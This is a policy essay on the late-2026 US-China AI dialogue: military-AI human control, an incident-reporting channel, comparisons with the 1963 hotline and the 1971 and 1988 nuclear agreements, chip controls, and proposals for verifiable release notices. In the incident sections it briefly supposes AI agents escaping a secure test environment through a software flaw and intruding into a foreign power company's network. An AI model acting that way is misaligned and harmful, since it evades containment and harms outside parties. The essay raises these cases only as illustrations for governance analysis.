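Bessent described the most concrete candidate for an agreement the next day. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These promises differ in scope, because a drone that picks one vehicle out of a convoy makes a military decision, but few officers would call the strike a major action. The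 Chinese account says only that AI should always remain under human control, and does not mention military decisions. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower but clearer statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

A promise to keep humans involved restricts how states use AI, but the two sides have announced no way to check it. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 also lacked a way to check compliance. The promise would be very hard to verify. An inspector could confirm that a weapon had an approval button, but not that the operator would have time to think before pressing it, or that a software update would not remove the button in wartime. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that as of 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

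The leaders' separate meeting with President Putin produced no new agreement on advanced technology either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Trump and Xi did agree to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship, and the plan could include AI. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

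### What each side would learn

Each government would learn something about AI in the other country from the incident channel and the exchange of testing practices, but little about how advanced that AI is.

| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents | The two sides agreed to set up a channel, but have published no triggers or deadlines |
| Methods of testing models before release | Bessent expects an exchange |
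| Results of those tests | No announced commitment |
| Chips and large training runs | No announced commitment |
| Unreleased models | No announced commitment |
| Checks on what either side reports | None announced |

Exchanging practices reveals much less than exchanging results. American officials could explain how they test whether a model can break into a computer network without saying how well any American model does. If Chinese officials adopted the method, both countries might catch more of their dangerous models before release, without either learning more about who was ahead.

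An incident report could reveal more. If a laboratory reports that an agent escaped from a secure test environment by finding a new software flaw, its rival learns that the laboratory has a model that can do that. This gives a government a reason to report late or leave out details, as with the safety warnings in Ding's model.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test gone wrong, Chinese officials might take it for the start of a military attack. A quick message explaining what had happened would give them a reason to wait, though they would have to decide whether to believe it.

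### The hotline and the launch notices

Berkowitz reports that some people have likened the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was actually a pair of teleprinter links. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, so in June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct connection, which opened on 30 August. Operators tested it every hour, and the leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The 1963 agreement specified cables and equipment but left the leaders free to decide what to send and when.

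Later agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union added duties. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to nuclear war. On 31 May 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch, including tests, of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gave the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads would land. It was valid for four days, so a notice for 10 June covered a launch on any day from 10 to 13 June.

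| Agreement | When a state must send a message | Required contents | Can the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Never | None | No |
| Accidents agreement (1971) | Immediately after certain nuclear accidents | Notice of the incident | Only if it detects the incident |
| Launch notification (1988) | At least 24 hours before a launch | Date, launch area and impact area | Yes, with satellites and radars |
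| AI incident channel (2026) | Not announced | Not announced | No method announced |

The 1988 agreement set no limits and included no inspections, but each side could verify that the other was complying. American infrared satellites detected the heat of Soviet missiles soon after launch, and Soviet satellites and radars watched for American ones. If either government had launched a missile without the required notice, the other would probably have detected it within minutes.

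AI incidents are rarely this visible to outsiders. If a country had ten serious incidents in a year and only three affected anyone outside the laboratory, its government could report just those three and look completely honest to its rival. The new channel is therefore closest to the 1963 hotline now, but it would resemble the 1971 agreement if the two sides agreed on which incidents they must report.

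A channel also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore urge the two governments to start talking regularly before they need the channel. Routine contact would help most if it included the technical staff who would have to explain an incident, since senior officials may not know for days what a model did.

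In a more encouraging precedent, China gave the United States some advance notice in September 2024 before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, even though the two countries have no launch-notification agreement. China was evidently willing to share information when silence might have alarmed others and the launch would soon be visible anyway.

### Chip controls and global rules

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few. Analysts think the new curbs could strain the truce, according to CNA's *Warm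 embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

These controls restrict Chinese AI without Beijing's agreement, and they make exchanging information about compute less attractive to China. A declaration of Chinese chips would show American officials how well the controls were working and where to tighten them. If it listed a cluster of smuggled chips, it might help them find the suppliers. The curbs on renting could also deprive Washington of some information. A Chinese company that rents chips in a third country leaves records with a cloud provider, which American officials may be able to obtain. If the company moves the work to domestic chips, American officials would have to rely more on spies and satellites.

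Bessent defended the controls by arguing that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said were already being used in cyberattacks. On this view, the United States should preserve the gap and talk only about risks that both countries share. Armstrong's race model gives some support to keeping a large gap, but it also implies that a laggard has less reason to take risks when it knows how far behind it is. The present arrangement gives the laggard little information about the size of the gap.

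Trump also told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance but is willing to keep talking to Washington. Asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, a ministry spokeswoman said that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese news site Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

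This disagreement need not stop the dialogue, because two countries can exchange information without global rules. But it may limit what China wants from the dialogue. Beijing has less reason to give Washington privileged access to Chinese laboratories if it hopes to set rules in a forum where most members are neither American allies nor leading AI developers.

### What Chinese commentators want next

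The most specific public agenda for the November round came from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It reported that people involved in the Chinese negotiations expected to move on to concrete questions, and it set out three directions:

1. The two sides would agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
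2. They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one.
3. They would place their talks in a wider framework in which more countries had a say.

The second item goes well beyond a hotline. Penalties for failing to report make sense only if the other side can detect the failure, so this proposal would eventually require some form of verification. Yuyuan Tantian does not say what form. It argues that without reports the two countries cannot build a record of cases or learn from them how risks develop.

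In the Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This overlaps with Bessent's wish to exchange testing practices. If both governments required companies to run certain tests, officials would at least have results they could later share.

### How much further to go

American specialists disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, favours "AI safety in parallel", in which each country works to make its own AI safer. This requires little trust, because a government that tests models for whether they could help terrorists make a pathogen protects its own citizens whatever its rival does. But parallel efforts do less to encourage precautions that slow a country down, because each government may still suspect the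 other of skipping them.

Authors at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have proposed a modest technical exchange. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a discussion that Brookings hosted in October. Technical exchanges can begin soon and, like the nuclear committee of Argentina and Brazil, can survive a change in relations between the leaders. But they leave out the hardest subject, how fast each side's AI is advancing.

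The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development. If the main danger is that each races because it fears the other, they will eventually have to discuss pace. But each would have little reason to trust the other's promise to slow down if it couldn't check whether the other had done so. Discussing pace would therefore give both a reason to develop verification, even before they agreed on any limit.

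Dodge and Hochberg, two American critics of arms control, argue that an AI arms control agreement would be a disastrous mistake because China would cheat. The Bismarck shows how a state can profit from a false declaration, and hidden AI projects would be harder to measure than a battleship. Their objection applies most strongly to limits, since a country that secretly exceeds a limit gains an advantage over one that respects it. If the two sides only exchange information, a deceived government can still build as fast as it likes. It could still be lulled into building less than it needs, so it should not relax because of a report it cannot check.

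### The next step that either side could check

The 2026 arrangement is a confidence-building measure and falls well short of verification without restriction. Even basic verification would require the two governments to declare some fact about their AI programmes and give each other a way to test it.

Incidents that cross the border are the easiest place to begin, because both sides hold some of the evidence. If an American laboratory's agent enters a Chinese company's network, the laboratory has logs of what the agent did, and the company may have logs of the intrusion. The governments could agree to report such an incident within 24 hours of discovering it, stating when it happened and which systems it affected. The recipient could compare the report with its own records without visiting a laboratory. However, a government might pass off deliberate espionage as an accident, and the recipient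 might not want to reveal which intrusions it could detect.

Such reports would contain little information about progress. Advance notice of major model releases, based on the 1988 agreement, would be a better first step towards verifying it. Two days before a release, one government would give the other the developer's name, the planned date and the model's scores on an agreed set of tests. Once the model was public, the other government could run similar tests.

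Suppose China declares a score of 62 per cent and American testers measure 55 per cent. If each side used its own random selection of 400 questions, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. With 2,000 questions each, the same gap would be strong evidence that the declaration was wrong or that the two sides had run the model differently.

The step would require few resources and reveal few secrets beyond those in the release itself. It would be somewhat lopsided, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, which American testers can run on their own machines, while most leading American models are available only through their developers' services. Washington would have to arrange access for Chinese testers. If the two governments managed this, they could move on to declaring large training runs or certifying tests of unreleased models,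 from which they would learn much more. Notices of releases would leave out the models that laboratories keep to themselves, just as the 1988 agreement covered missile launches but not the missiles still in their silos.
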